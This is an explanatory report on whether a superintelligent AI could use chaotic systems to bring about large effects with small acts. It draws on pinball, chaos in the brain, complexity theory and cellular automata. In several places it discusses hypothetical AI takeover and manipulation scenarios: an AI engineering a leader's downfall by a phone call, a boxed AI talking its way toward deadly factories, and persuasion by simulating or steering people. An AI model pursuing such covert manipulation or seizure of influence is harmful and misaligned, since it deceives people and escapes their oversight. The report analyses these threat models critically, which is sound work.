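# How far a capable AI could find small interventions with large effects in complex systems

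## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Accounts of the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes suppose that a sufficiently intelligent system could change the world with a message, a trade or a phone call whose consequences nobody else could foresee. This report calls such an act a small intervention, meaning one that takes little money or effort compared with the change the actor wants from it. Whether a machine could find such acts and aim them depends partly on the machine, but at least as much on how weather, power grids, markets and crowds behave. Most of the relevant evidence comes from people who studied those systems for other reasons.

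The economist David Friedman gave a concrete example of the idea in a blog post of July 2025. An AI calls a number in Tbilisi and hangs up when someone answers. Through a series of effects that no human could calculate, the Russian president's cook later takes the wrong bottle off a shelf and serves the president something he is allergic to. Friedman implies that this leads to a change of government, and adds that enough such interventions would settle the world into whatever pattern the AI chose. He left open whether this could happen, because he thought it depended on how unpredictable chaos is, and that on one answer only a god could do it.

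The machine in the story is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people or large organisations at nearly all intellectual work. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask readers of *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, to assume at least a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years.

Friedman's story combines three questions that may have different answers. Is there any call someone could make today that would bring the government down? Could anyone identify that call beforehand? And could anyone use it to get the outcome they want, given that the next government might be one they like even less?

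It is easy to accept that small interventions with large effects exist. Friedman remarks that a few minor changes in Wuhan or at Mar-a-Lago might have put us in a very different place. But if one abandoned phone call can redirect history, so can events as common as a missed bus. The more sensitive the world is, the more such acts there are, and the harder it becomes to pick one and know what it will do. Showing that they exist therefore doesn't show that somebody clever enough could choose among them, though it is easy to assume this without noticing.

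### Leverage points

The places where the AI would need to push are called "leverage points". Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist who built computer models of economies and ecosystems, made the term widely known with her 1999 essay *Leverage Points: Places to Intervene in a System*. The essay's opening lines, which appear on Sustainability Leaders Network's *Donella Meadows Publications* page, describe them as places in a complex system, such as a company, a city or a living body, where a small shift in one thing can produce big changes in everything.

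Meadows repeated a warning from her teacher Jay Forrester, who founded the modelling method she used. He had found that people who work inside a system often know quite well where its leverage points are, but push them in the wrong direction. She cited his 1969 model of a city, in which subsidised low-income housing was a leverage point, but the city and its poor residents did better with less of it. Critics disputed that model. Even if they were right, someone can know where a system is sensitive without knowing which way it will move.

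Her essay gives the phone call less support than the shared vocabulary might suggest. She ranked the places to intervene in a system and put adjustments to numbers, such as taxes and standards, near the bottom. She put the system's rules, its goals and the assumptions behind them near the top, and noted that societies resist changes to those assumptions more than any other change.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

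The phone call relies on chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, even though the rules contain no randomness. Edward Lorenz encountered this when rounding one number in a weather simulation changed the whole result. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which small differences grow. If two copies of a chaotic system start a small distance d apart, they are roughly d·e^(λt) apart after a time t, as long as the gap stays small compared with the system's full range of movement.

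Now suppose that a forecaster knows the starting state with some initial error and can live with a larger one. Setting the grown error equal to the tolerable error and solving for time gives

T = (1/λ) ln(tolerable error / initial error).

T is the forecast horizon. If the tolerable error is as large as the system's ordinary variation, a detailed forecast for any date beyond T is no better than a long-run average.

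The prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision of the initial data, as Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day. Measuring the starting state ten times better then adds ln(10)/λ, or 6.6 days, to the horizon, and measuring it a million times better adds about 40 days. To gain those 40 days, a network of thermometers that reads to a tenth of a degree would have to read to a ten-millionth of a degree everywhere that matters. A more capable AI can shrink the initial error by placing instruments well or inferring what they missed, and it can repair a faulty model, but thinking harder does not change λ. The formula also assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. Where the smallest errors grow fastest, extra precision extends the horizon even less.

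Friedman tried to put something like this formula into words. Perhaps the outcome four days ahead depends on the fourth decimal place of the data, five days ahead on the fifth and a month ahead on the twentieth, in which case a superintelligence might be able to predict far enough ahead for its purposes. Or perhaps any change, however small, can alter the outcome, in which case it is hard to see how any AI could use the effect. These possibilities are compatible in a chaotic system, because every decimal place eventually matters but only a limited number matter by any given date. An AI's ability to use the effect therefore depends on whether the date it cares about comes before the horizon.

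Two readers who replied to Friedman raised a different objection. They could believe that an AI might work out the answer from a complete description of the world, but not that it could get such a description. Heninger and Johnson give reasons to agree with them. Instruments have finite precision, theories are trustworthy only where they have been tested, computers introduce numerical error, and no system is fully isolated from outside forces. Thermal noise and quantum effects set a more basic limit, because no instrument can remove them.

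The AI would also struggle to aim the phone call, because the same growth that spoils its forecast gives the call its large effect. The call's small disturbance and the small error in the AI's knowledge of the world both grow by roughly the same factor, so the ratio between them stays about the same. If the error starts out larger than the disturbance, then by the time the call matters, the things the AI did not know matter more. To steer the outcome with one call, the AI would need to know everything else of consequence, including who else is phoning and whether the cook slept badly, with an error smaller than the call's own disturbance.

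### Predicting and steering

All of this applies to someone who acts once and waits. Steering, which means acting on a system repeatedly and correcting after each new observation, requires far less precision. In the system whose errors double every two days, an error left alone for 40 days grows about a million-fold. Someone who observes the system once a day and pushes it back has to cope only with the growth between observations, a factor of about 1.4. Instruments slightly more precise than the tolerable error are enough to keep this up indefinitely, provided the pushes are strong and prompt enough to undo the drift. In the same way, a person can balance a broom on one palm without being able to predict which way it would fall if left alone.

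So an unpredictable system can still be controllable. Meadows was warier. In "Dancing With Systems", she called it a terrible mistake to expect systems analysis and computing power to make prediction and control possible. She advised watching what a system does and responding to it, which is close to steering but less ambitious than what an engineer would attempt.

Steering also changes the scenario. Friedman's remark about doing the trick enough times seems to suggest steering, but an AI that steered a country's politics would have to observe the country closely and keep acting for months or years. Taken together, its actions might no longer be a small intervention, and each one would give somebody another chance to notice.

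### When a search is hard

Even with good enough measurements and a good enough model, the AI still has to choose what to do. To choose a single act, it can simulate each candidate and keep the best. This can take a lot of computation, because some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method computes their outcome much faster than running them step by step. Searching through combinations of acts takes far more, because there are about eight trillion ways to choose five acts from a thousand, and more than 10^23 ways to choose ten.

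Complexity theory classifies such searches by how much computation they require. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP contains those for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody knows a method for any NP-hard problem that is fast on every instance. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check a list of 300 names by looking up all 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

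An NP-hard problem may still be manageable in practice, because the label concerns exact answers to the worst instances. If P and NP differ, every method is slow or wrong on some inputs, but those need not be the inputs that arise in an actual power grid or parliament. A schemer would also usually settle for a good act rather than the best one. Fortnow observed in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that modern tools often solve or closely approximate practical instances of these problems, so a proof of hardness is now a reason to try other approaches rather than give up. But even approximation can be NP-hard. On his blog *Shtetl-Optimized*, Scott Aaronson described OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a whole range of optimisation problems it is NP-hard, again in the worst case, to do even slightly better than one standard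 approximation technique.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that he believed P and NP differ but expected no proof in his lifetime. In late October, OpenAI and then Anthropic had disproved a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. The hypothesis was that any method for solving 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn), for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives OpenAI's running time as 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n), apart from a factor that matters little. This grows slightly more slowly than any true exponential. OpenAI's proof came with a version in Lean, a language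 in which a computer checks every step, and outside researchers soon wrote simpler proofs. By the end of November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had written an elementary one of 18 pages, as Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

This changes very little for anyone looking for leverage points. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the hardness results built on the hypothesis survive almost intact on a weaker assumption from 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. The algorithms also do not help in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method overtakes the best earlier ones. For counting the solutions of formulas with as many conditions as variables, the threshold is about 2^420 conditions even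 after Majdoddin's own improvements, while the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the solvers already in everyday use. He also says that, apart from code-breaking, he is running out of real problems that would need P = NP.

A second result, in November, gave some support to P ≠ NP. Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about computations that use only addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that such computations could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so whether P ≠ NP remained open. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 97% before the October refutation, 95% after it and 96% after the algebraic proofs. Even a final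 answer might reveal little about real searches, since P ≠ NP is compatible with programs that work well on every instance anyone cares about. People have to study a particular system to learn how hard it is to find a small intervention in it.

### Five requirements

Genewein and colleagues hold that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. They list limits of the kinds described above, but concede that the list does not easily show whether a particular feat is possible. Five requirements make the comparison between systems more definite. A system need not meet them all equally well, because frequent correction can make up for mediocre measurements and a rough model.

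1. The actor can measure the state. How finely depends on the size of the act and on how long it must run before it takes effect. In human affairs much of the state is in people's heads.
2. The model is accurate. It has to be right about the situation that the act creates, which may be one that nobody has observed before.
3. The search is affordable. The cost includes simulating each candidate or, where simulation fails, trying it out in the world, at the speed at which the world runs.
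4. The actor can correct the act as it unfolds. This takes continued access, and a system slow enough to leave time for a response.
5. The system does not react against the act. A storm does not change course because somebody has forecast it. Traders, voters and security services form reactive systems, whose members change their behaviour when they learn of a forecast or notice an intervention, and a model fitted to their past conduct can fail because somebody has started to use it.

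## Pinball and the argument that chaos limits any intelligence

Pinball meets three of these requirements. The physics is simple, a computer can simulate a shot faster than the ball can make it, and the ball does not react to forecasts. Only measurement and correction are in doubt, so the game isolates the effect of chaos on an intelligent player. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, used it to argue that chaos limits the skill of any intelligence. He wrote the piece for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI.

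### Twelve bounces

Heninger reduces the table to three round disks near the top. Each disk has radius R, and the three form an equilateral triangle with a gap of L between any two. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no energy when it bounces, so its speed stays constant. The player launches the ball and wants it to keep bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

Imagine two launches towards the same disk, along parallel lines a tiny distance db apart. If the ball's line of travel passes a distance b from the disk's centre, the ball hits the disk at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ. The two balls therefore hit at slightly different angles, and the difference is dθ = db / (R cos θ). A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the bounce doubles this difference, and the two paths separate at an angle of 2dθ. By the time they have crossed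 the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2L·dθ apart. Substituting for dθ gives

new distance ≥ (2L / (R cos θ)) · db ≥ (2L / R) · db,

because cos θ is never more than 1. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, so N bounces multiply it by at least (2L/R)^N.

Heninger takes R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm as realistic sizes, which makes the factor 5. If the player can place the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10^-10 m, twelve bounces multiply that error by 5^12, or about 2.4 × 10^8, which makes it 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one of the two balls is heading for the centre of the next disk, the other misses it. Five is a lower bound, because glancing hits multiply the error by more and Heninger ignores any error in the ball's initial velocity.

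With real launchers, the ball becomes unpredictable much sooner. If the launcher is accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, this happens at the fourth bounce, and if it is accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre, at the seventh. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence might beat us at predicting the ball after eight bounces, by designing better cameras or machining a more precise table, but he denies that anything could predict it past twelve.

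His reason is that quantum mechanics forbids placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, which overstates the quantum limit. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely anyone can fix an object's position and velocity together, but it is less strict for heavier objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, it would allow a precision of around 10^-17 m, enough for about 22 bounces. The roughness of the metal would ruin the shot long before that. Correcting this barely weakens his argument, because a launch ten million times more precise gains the player only ten more bounces.

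### From bounces to planned accidents

Heninger and Aysja Johnson applied this to AI risk in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). They describe a story in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly alters its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow, which ends with factories that can kill everyone. They call such arguments ridiculous because at some point the chain will run into a chaotic system whose future nobody can predict. They had never found the story in writing and said they were relying on oral tradition, but Friedman's call to Tbilisi, two years later, is a written example.

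Nobody has measured how fast errors grow along a chain of human events, so the figure of twelve from pinball can't be applied to phone calls. Some long chains are also predictable. A row of dominoes stays predictable at any length because each domino falls the same way whether it is hit hard or gently, so small errors die out. An AI could plan a chain of that kind, for instance by reporting a real fraud to an official whose job is to act on it. But Friedman's AI needs a chain that magnifies the effect of a wrong-number call, and such a chain also magnifies the AI's errors.

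Hastings Greer, who writes software for designing trebuchets (catapults driven by a falling weight), has seen computer searches find such chains. In the discussion under *Applications of Chaos*, a September 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, he explained that a simple search for the longest throw soon produces absurd machines whose performance depends on coincidences that disappear if the starting conditions change even slightly. One remedy is to simulate each design several times with small disturbances and stop once the simulations diverge. Greer was using another that takes less computation, which is to let the projectile's direction of travel rotate only once before release, because errors in these machines tend to double when parts rotate.

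An AI that searched a simulated world for the best possible phone call would have the same trouble. It would find many calls that brought down a government in the simulation, but nearly all of them would fail in the real world. A competent planner would test the calls as Greer proposes and discard the ones that failed. People might well be able to understand the plans that remained.

### Chaos in the brain

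Most of the chains of cause and effect that matter to AI risk involve people. AI Impacts argues that chaos in the brain would make people harder to manipulate. If an AI could run an accurate copy of someone's brain, it could try a thousand opening sentences on the copy and use the one that worked. Heninger and Johnson put the Lyapunov time of chaos in neurons, roughly the time it takes a small difference to double or triple, at less than a second. They conclude that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within a second.

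That argument needs a small correction, because the Lyapunov time is not the forecast horizon. By the horizon formula, a copy accurate to one part in a million would track the original for about 14 Lyapunov times. That is still only seconds, and a persuader usually cares about what somebody will do tomorrow or next month.

There is good evidence of chaos in small parts of the brain, but poor evidence of it in the brain as a whole. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), which relies largely on a 2003 review by Korn and Faure, reviews this evidence by scale. The best experiments on single cells use the squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre half a millimetre thick. It fires steadily, periodically or chaotically depending on the conditions, though some laboratory conditions were far from those in a living squid. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is on the Brink of Chaos* also finds the strongest evidence in single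 cells.

Experiments have also found chaos in the senses. When a light flashes at a retina fewer than nine times a second, each flash produces the same response. Above nine flashes a second the response repeats only every second flash, above twelve only every fourth, and above fifteen it becomes chaotic. This repeated doubling is a well-known route into chaos. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that handles smell is chaotic until the animal meets a smell it has learned, and then settles into a regular rhythm.

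Recordings of the whole human brain come mostly from electrodes on the scalp, each of which picks up millions of neurons at once. According to AI Impacts, these recordings are clearly chaotic during an epileptic seizure, but researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or merely noise. More recent work has not settled this. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational study in which two neuroscientists suggest that chaos helps brains estimate probabilities. The study examined how a brain could use chaos, so it can't show how much chaos real brains contain.

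The argument about persuasion also depends on an assumption that none of these experiments tested, which is that small disturbances grow from molecules to neurons, from neurons to whole regions of the brain, and from there to what the person does. If they average out at any level, they won't affect the person's behavior. Heninger and Johnson think that disturbances probably do grow through every level for some important part of the brain in some circumstances, but they concede that this is hard to show. Even then, a copied brain would only need to get the person's decision right, and it might give the same answer to a question as the original even if all its neurons soon fired at different moments.

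A good deal of human behaviour is predictable. Someone who has been a vegetarian for thirty years will not order the steak tonight. AI Impacts describes the strong claim, that people's long-term behaviour is unpredictable in general, as clearly false, and offers several explanations. The relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic, or their chaos may have stable averages. People can also predict others by imagining themselves in their place, which works because human brains have a similar structure. Heninger and Johnson suspect that such rules of thumb may predict people better than a detailed simulation would, just as averages predict the weather better than simulations do beyond the forecast horizon.

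An AI could also use rules of thumb. Swindlers send the same letter to a million people, rely on the few who reply, and adjust what they say to each reply, all without simulating anyone's neurons. A long conversation lets a persuader steer, correcting every few seconds for whatever the last sentence failed to do. Chaos in the brain makes it harder to find a single sentence that will reliably make a particular person do a particular thing next month, but it is much less of an obstacle to a persuader who can keep talking to that person.

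Heninger and Johnson also infer that even a superintelligence plausibly could not become much better at persuasion than the most capable human brainwashers. They name the obvious check, finding out how well brainwashing works, but they had not carried it out, so the low limit on persuasion is a guess.

### People plan in a chaotic world too

Several readers replied that the argument, if sound, would apply equally to human beings, who have nevertheless flown to the moon. According to the argument, a superintelligence could not achieve much because achieving goals requires prediction, and the world is full of chaotic systems that nobody can predict.

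Heninger anticipated the objection, at least for pinball. He asks how some people get so much better at the game than others if the ball's motion is unpredictable, and answers that professionals keep the ball away from the disks. They catch it on a flipper, bring it under control and shoot it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers.

The disagreement is then about how much of the world is like the ramp. Chaos would keep an AI close to human level only if people had already found most of the ramps, and the pinball example doesn't show whether they have.

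Sotala made a similar point several years earlier in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, replying to the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence and another sceptic, Anderson. They argued that beyond some level, extra intelligence brings little benefit, because the number of possibilities to evaluate in an unpredictable environment grows so fast that each improvement becomes exponentially harder. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits of this kind, but answers that their existence "does not imply that humans would be particularly close to the limits".

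Sotala gives some reasons to think that we are not close. The psychologist Gary Klein found that when people run through a situation in their heads, they manage only about three causes and six steps. Sotala retells Klein's example of a professor who used just three variables, inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate, to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. The forecast was fairly accurate. The professor's main error was to believe the government's word that it would close unproductive plants, when in practice the government was more cautious. Less expert economists considered two variables, and their forecasts mostly reflected their political views. If a third variable helps that much, a machine that can handle thousands might do a good deal better, although Sotala says the size of the advantage is unclear.

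The physicist's pinball table offers some support to both sides. Improving the launcher's accuracy from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom extends the prediction horizon from about four bounces to twelve. A machine that could build the better launcher could predict three times as far ahead as its rivals, which could decide any contest that lasted ten bounces but would give it almost no advantage in a contest of a thousand. So a great deal depends on how far ahead the AI has to predict to beat people, who face the same chaos with worse instruments.

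A player can also stop trying to predict individual balls and rely on statistics. A casino cannot predict where a roulette ball will land, but it still makes money over many spins. Similarly, an AI that sought influence through any minister or company, rather than a particular one, could make many small attempts with good odds. But AI Impacts notes that some chaotic systems switch between quite different patterns of behaviour, and their averages can be as hard to predict as the details.

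### Steering the ball

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, was the pinball essay's harshest critic. In the discussion under *Applications of Chaos*, he called its reasoning a giant non sequitur because predicting a ball's path is different from skill in manipulating it. Professionals learn to get high scores however chaotic the ball's bounces off the disks are. Another reader defended Heninger, pointing out that he had called the ball unpredictable only beyond twelve bounces and had described how professionals avoid the chaotic part of the table.

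The defence is fair to most of the essay, but Heninger also wrote that a player who cannot predict what will happen "cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well". The professional players he discusses show this is wrong. His limit holds for the game he defined, in which the player launches the ball and may not touch it again.

Gwern made a more interesting objection in a comment on the original essay. He argued that small causes have large effects in unstable systems, which makes these systems hard to predict but also means that a small push is enough to control them. He added that speed, good prediction and force can substitute for one another. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is extremely unstable, yet engineers confine it with control systems that are very fast but not very sophisticated. Since the 1990s, engineers have had methods for controlling chaos with small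 pushes, which a later section describes.

Suppose a device on Heninger's table could see the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it once between bounces. The error would grow about fivefold by the next disk, to half a millimetre, so nudges of roughly that size would keep the ball among the disks for as long as the device ran. The device would have to track the ball continuously and make a great many of these nudges. A player who could only launch the ball and wait would need a precision finer than an atom to reach even the thirteenth bounce.

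Friedman's caller can't make corrections after hanging up. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's work added that other people are also correcting the system, often from closer by, and that they can cancel an outsider's push with much less intelligence than the outsider needed to choose it. For example, if the president's cook has an assistant who reads labels, the plan fails however well the AI understood chaos.

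Gwern also pointed out that nobody has to play by the rules. Someone who badly wanted a high score could move the ball with a magnet, open the back of the machine or pay a professional to play. The cheapest way to reduce hurricane damage might be to quietly change tax and insurance rules decades earlier, so that fewer people build houses on the coast. Chaos theory rules out none of these methods. They are also very different from an act whose consequences nobody could foresee, because anyone can see why they would work.

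In a 2018 blog post, *The other butterfly effect*, the mathematician John D. Cook challenged the idea that sensitive systems are easy to steer. He argued that a butterfly's wings usually have no effect, even in a chaotic system, because such systems are sensitive only in certain ways and circumstances. At other times, even a large disturbance may have little effect. Cook thought people should first ask which aspects of a system they can steer at all, rather than assume, as newcomers to complex systems tend to, that leverage points are everywhere and only need to be found. He also suggested that changing a system's structure may work better than adjusting its inputs.

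A reader asked Cook for evidence, and the page shows no reply. *Butterfly effects*, a letter in Physics Today from researchers who study Lorenz's models, supports Cook on the butterfly. The researchers conclude that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules damps out such a small disturbance. They distinguish this from the equations' sensitive dependence on initial conditions, which they do not dispute.

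Heninger's table illustrates what Cook meant. With no friction and perfect bounces, the ball's path depends only on geometry, not on its speed. A hard shove along the line of travel only gets the ball to each disk sooner, while a sideways push of one atom's width completely changes its path after the twelfth bounce. Gwern made a related claim, that a system which is very sensitive at some points must be very insensitive at others. This table is insensitive to pushes in one direction, but it has no insensitive places, since every bounce multiplies a sideways error by at least five. A real table does have insensitive places, the flippers and ramps, which a designer put there.

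Averages also help explain Cook's bull. Two launches that differ slightly will soon follow completely different paths, but over thousands of launches the average number of bounces will barely change. To change the average, somebody has to move a disk. Moving a disk is also a single act, and its effect lasts without further attention, so the limit on acting once and waiting does not apply to it. But it takes a screwdriver and access to the machine, and the next player will probably notice.

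Cook and Gwern both think that sensitivity is uneven, so Cook does not refute Gwern. They disagree about how often an actor can find the sensitive moment and be there to use it. That depends on the system, and neither offers a general answer.

Nobody can choose one slight disturbance, leave it to grow through a chaotic system and get a particular result beyond the forecast horizon. This does not imply a general limit on what AI could do, and Heninger and Johnson, writing for AI Impacts, come close to saying so. They concede that many of the systems people care about are hard to prove chaotic, and that engineers can sometimes remove or control the chaos. They also think it unlikely that humans with narrower AI tools could compete successfully with a superintelligence.

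## Cellular automata and processes that cannot be computed faster than they run

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. At every step, all the cells update together by a fixed rule that depends only on a cell and its neighbours. Unlike pinball, it poses no measurement problem, because the whole state can be written down exactly and a computer can apply the rule without rounding errors. The only difficulty is computation. John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam introduced these systems in the 1940s to simulate self-reproduction, and physicists later used them as simple models of complicated processes.

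### Rule 30 by hand

The simplest automata have a single row of cells, each white (0) or black (1). A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible arrangements, so a rule is a list of eight next values, and there are 2^8 = 256 such "elementary" rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who studied them in the 1980s, numbered each rule by reading its eight values, from the one for 111 down to the one for 000, as a binary number. Rule 30 is 00011110. Under this rule, a cell takes its left neighbour's value if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both white, and the opposite value otherwise.

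Suppose the row starts with one black cell. The cell to its left is in the arrangement 001, the black cell itself in 010, and the cell to its right in 100. The rule gives 1 for all three, so after one step there are three black cells. The table shows four steps of this run next to a second run that starts with an extra black cell just to the left of the original one.

| Step | One black cell | One extra black cell | Cells that differ (x) |
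|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `00000100000` | `00001100000` | `....x......` |
| 1 | `00001110000` | `00011010000` | `...x.x.....` |
| 2 | `00011001000` | `00110011000` | `..x.x.x....` |
| 3 | `00110111100` | `01101110100` | `.x.xx..x...` |
| 4 | `01100100010` | `11001000110` | `x.x.xx..x..` |

By step 4 the two runs disagree in five cells, spread over a stretch of nine. A difference can travel at most one cell per step in each direction, so a cell's value after t steps depends on only 2t + 1 of the starting cells. The spread resembles chaos, but the forecasting problem is different. Predicting an extra bounce in pinball required a finer measurement of the same ball, while predicting an extra step here requires knowing two more starting cells, each either black or white. Someone who knows all the starting cells that a value depends on can calculate it exactly, however many steps ahead it is, so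 there is no forecast horizon.

### Wolfram's claim, and what is proved

Doing the calculation directly for t steps takes about t² updates on an ordinary computer, or about a million for a thousand steps. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* gives the count for grids of any dimension, and notes that a parallel computer, which updates many cells at once, still needs about t rounds.

Some rules can be predicted with far less computation than running them takes. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. After 1,024 steps, or any other power of two, a cell is black if exactly one of the two starting cells that many places to its left and right was black, so a forecaster can check those two cells and skip the steps in between. The effects of changing one cell spread as far under Rule 90 as under Rule 30, so a system can be very sensitive to small changes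 and still have a shortcut.

Wolfram claimed that many rules have no such route, and called them computationally irreducible. Finding their state after t steps, he held, requires running the automaton for t steps or doing a computation of equivalent size. He based this on numerical experiments, and proposed it for most rules whose patterns look random, such as Rule 30, or contain local structures that move and collide, such as Rule 110. He also argued that irreducible processes are common in nature and that this explains why physicists do so badly with complex systems. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), call the definition somewhat loose, because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of machine. Wolfram also allowed for "superficial" savings. For example, a program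 can store the results for every short block of cells and then jump several steps at a time, which makes it faster by a constant factor.

Mathematicians have proved something close to the claim for Rule 110. Under this rule, a white cell copies its right neighbour, and a black cell stays black unless both neighbours are black. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can. *Threshold-based Network Structural Dynamics* (2021) explains that the starting row holds both a program and its input, and if the program halts, the row settles into a state that repeats forever. Alan Turing had shown that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will halt. So no method can tell, for every starting row, whether Rule 110 will ever settle.

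That result concerns an unlimited future. A planner usually wants to know about a particular date, and running the automaton to that date will always give the answer. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) reports that Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve quickly, and some of them can be solved much faster when many processors share the work. For predicting t steps of an automaton, such a speedup would mean that the number of rounds grows only like a power of the logarithm of t, so a million steps could take a few hundred rounds. If any P-complete problem had such a fast parallel method, every problem in P would have one. Most complexity theorists think that some problems in P have to be done largely in sequence, and if they are right, there is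 no such method for predicting Rule 110.

P-completeness still leaves room for smaller shortcuts. For lattice gases, which model a fluid as particles hopping around a grid, *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* shows that any parallel method needs at least about the square root of t rounds to predict t steps, again on an unproved assumption. A method that reached this limit would predict a million steps in about a thousand rounds. Moreover, an automaton that can run any program need not be P-complete to predict. *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) describes automata that can run any program, but so inefficiently that, on a standard assumption, predicting them is easier than solving a P-complete problem. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a paper about AI, therefore goes too far when it infers from Rule 110's ability to run any program that finding a cell's value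 "requires simulating each step in sequence, without shortcuts".

How simple a rule looks doesn't show how hard it is to predict. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) studies freezing majority rules, in which a cell that has changed stays changed. In a single row, all freezing rules have fast parallel prediction methods. In a two-dimensional construction, one majority rule still has a fast method, but predicting a similar rule with a slightly wider neighbourhood is P-complete. Israeli and Goldenfeld use undecidability to make irreducibility precise, and they knew of no proof of it for Rule 30 or any other elementary rule except 110.

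Irreducibility is less of an obstacle to planning than it first appears, because it limits how much computation a prediction can skip, not how fast a computer can do it. If a row of street lamps followed Rule 110 at one step per second, a laptop could work out any lamp's state at this time tomorrow in a few seconds. It could also try a thousand different changes to today's lamps and keep the best. All of this takes little computation compared with the NP-hard searches described earlier. But simulating every part of a city or the atmosphere would need a computer far bigger than anyone could build, so a forecaster has to find a rougher description that is good enough.

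### Predicting the blocks instead of the cells

Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for such descriptions systematically, first in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) and then in the longer 2006 paper. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and chose a way to summarise each block, usually as a single black or white cell. Then they looked for a new rule that acts on the summaries alone. For every starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then summarising had to give exactly the same result as summarising first and running the new rule for one step. This is a strict form of coarse-graining, which means describing a system by blocks or averages.

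They found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. Rule 30 was among the 16 failures, though they suspected that more computing power would have produced a description. Some of the 240 descriptions don't help with prediction, because a coarse rule can be as complicated as the original. One description of Rule 110, for example, uses blocks of six cells but merges only two of the 64 possible blocks, so it makes the rule's behavior no easier to predict.

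Rule 146 is a better case. Its patterns look random, and the effect of changing one cell can spread without limit. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three cells and counted a block as black only if all three were black. The blocks then follow Rule 128, under which a block stays black only if both its neighbours are black. Solid black regions therefore shrink from both ends at a constant rate, whatever the disorder around them. One can calculate by hand that a run of 33 black blocks, or 99 cells, will be gone after 51 steps.

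A forecast of this kind also shows where to intervene. Turning the middle cell of that run white splits the run into two runs of 16 blocks each, and both are gone after 24 steps. Changing one cell therefore halves how long the whole region lasts, and this effect is easy to foresee. Changing a cell in the disordered part of the row, without completing a black block, may alter the fine pattern everywhere but will never change the colour of a block. The coarse description is predictable because changes like this don't affect it.

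This creates a problem for the story of the phone call to Tbilisi. If an act shows up in the coarse description, other people can use the same description to foresee its effects. The description doesn't help the planner choose an act that it leaves out, even though such an act may change many details, so the planner has to simulate every cell again. A more capable AI could still gain an advantage by finding a coarse description that nobody else has found.

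Israeli and Goldenfeld's results show that a world full of irreducible processes need not be unforeseeable. Their traffic example, Rule 184, is a crude model of a one-lane road in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Summarising pairs of cells by how many cars they contain gives an exact rule for where the jams will be, which is what most people who ask about traffic want to know. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses irreducibility to argue that people cannot predict exactly what a superintelligence will do. But his *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld as evidence that some broader features of such systems may be predictable.

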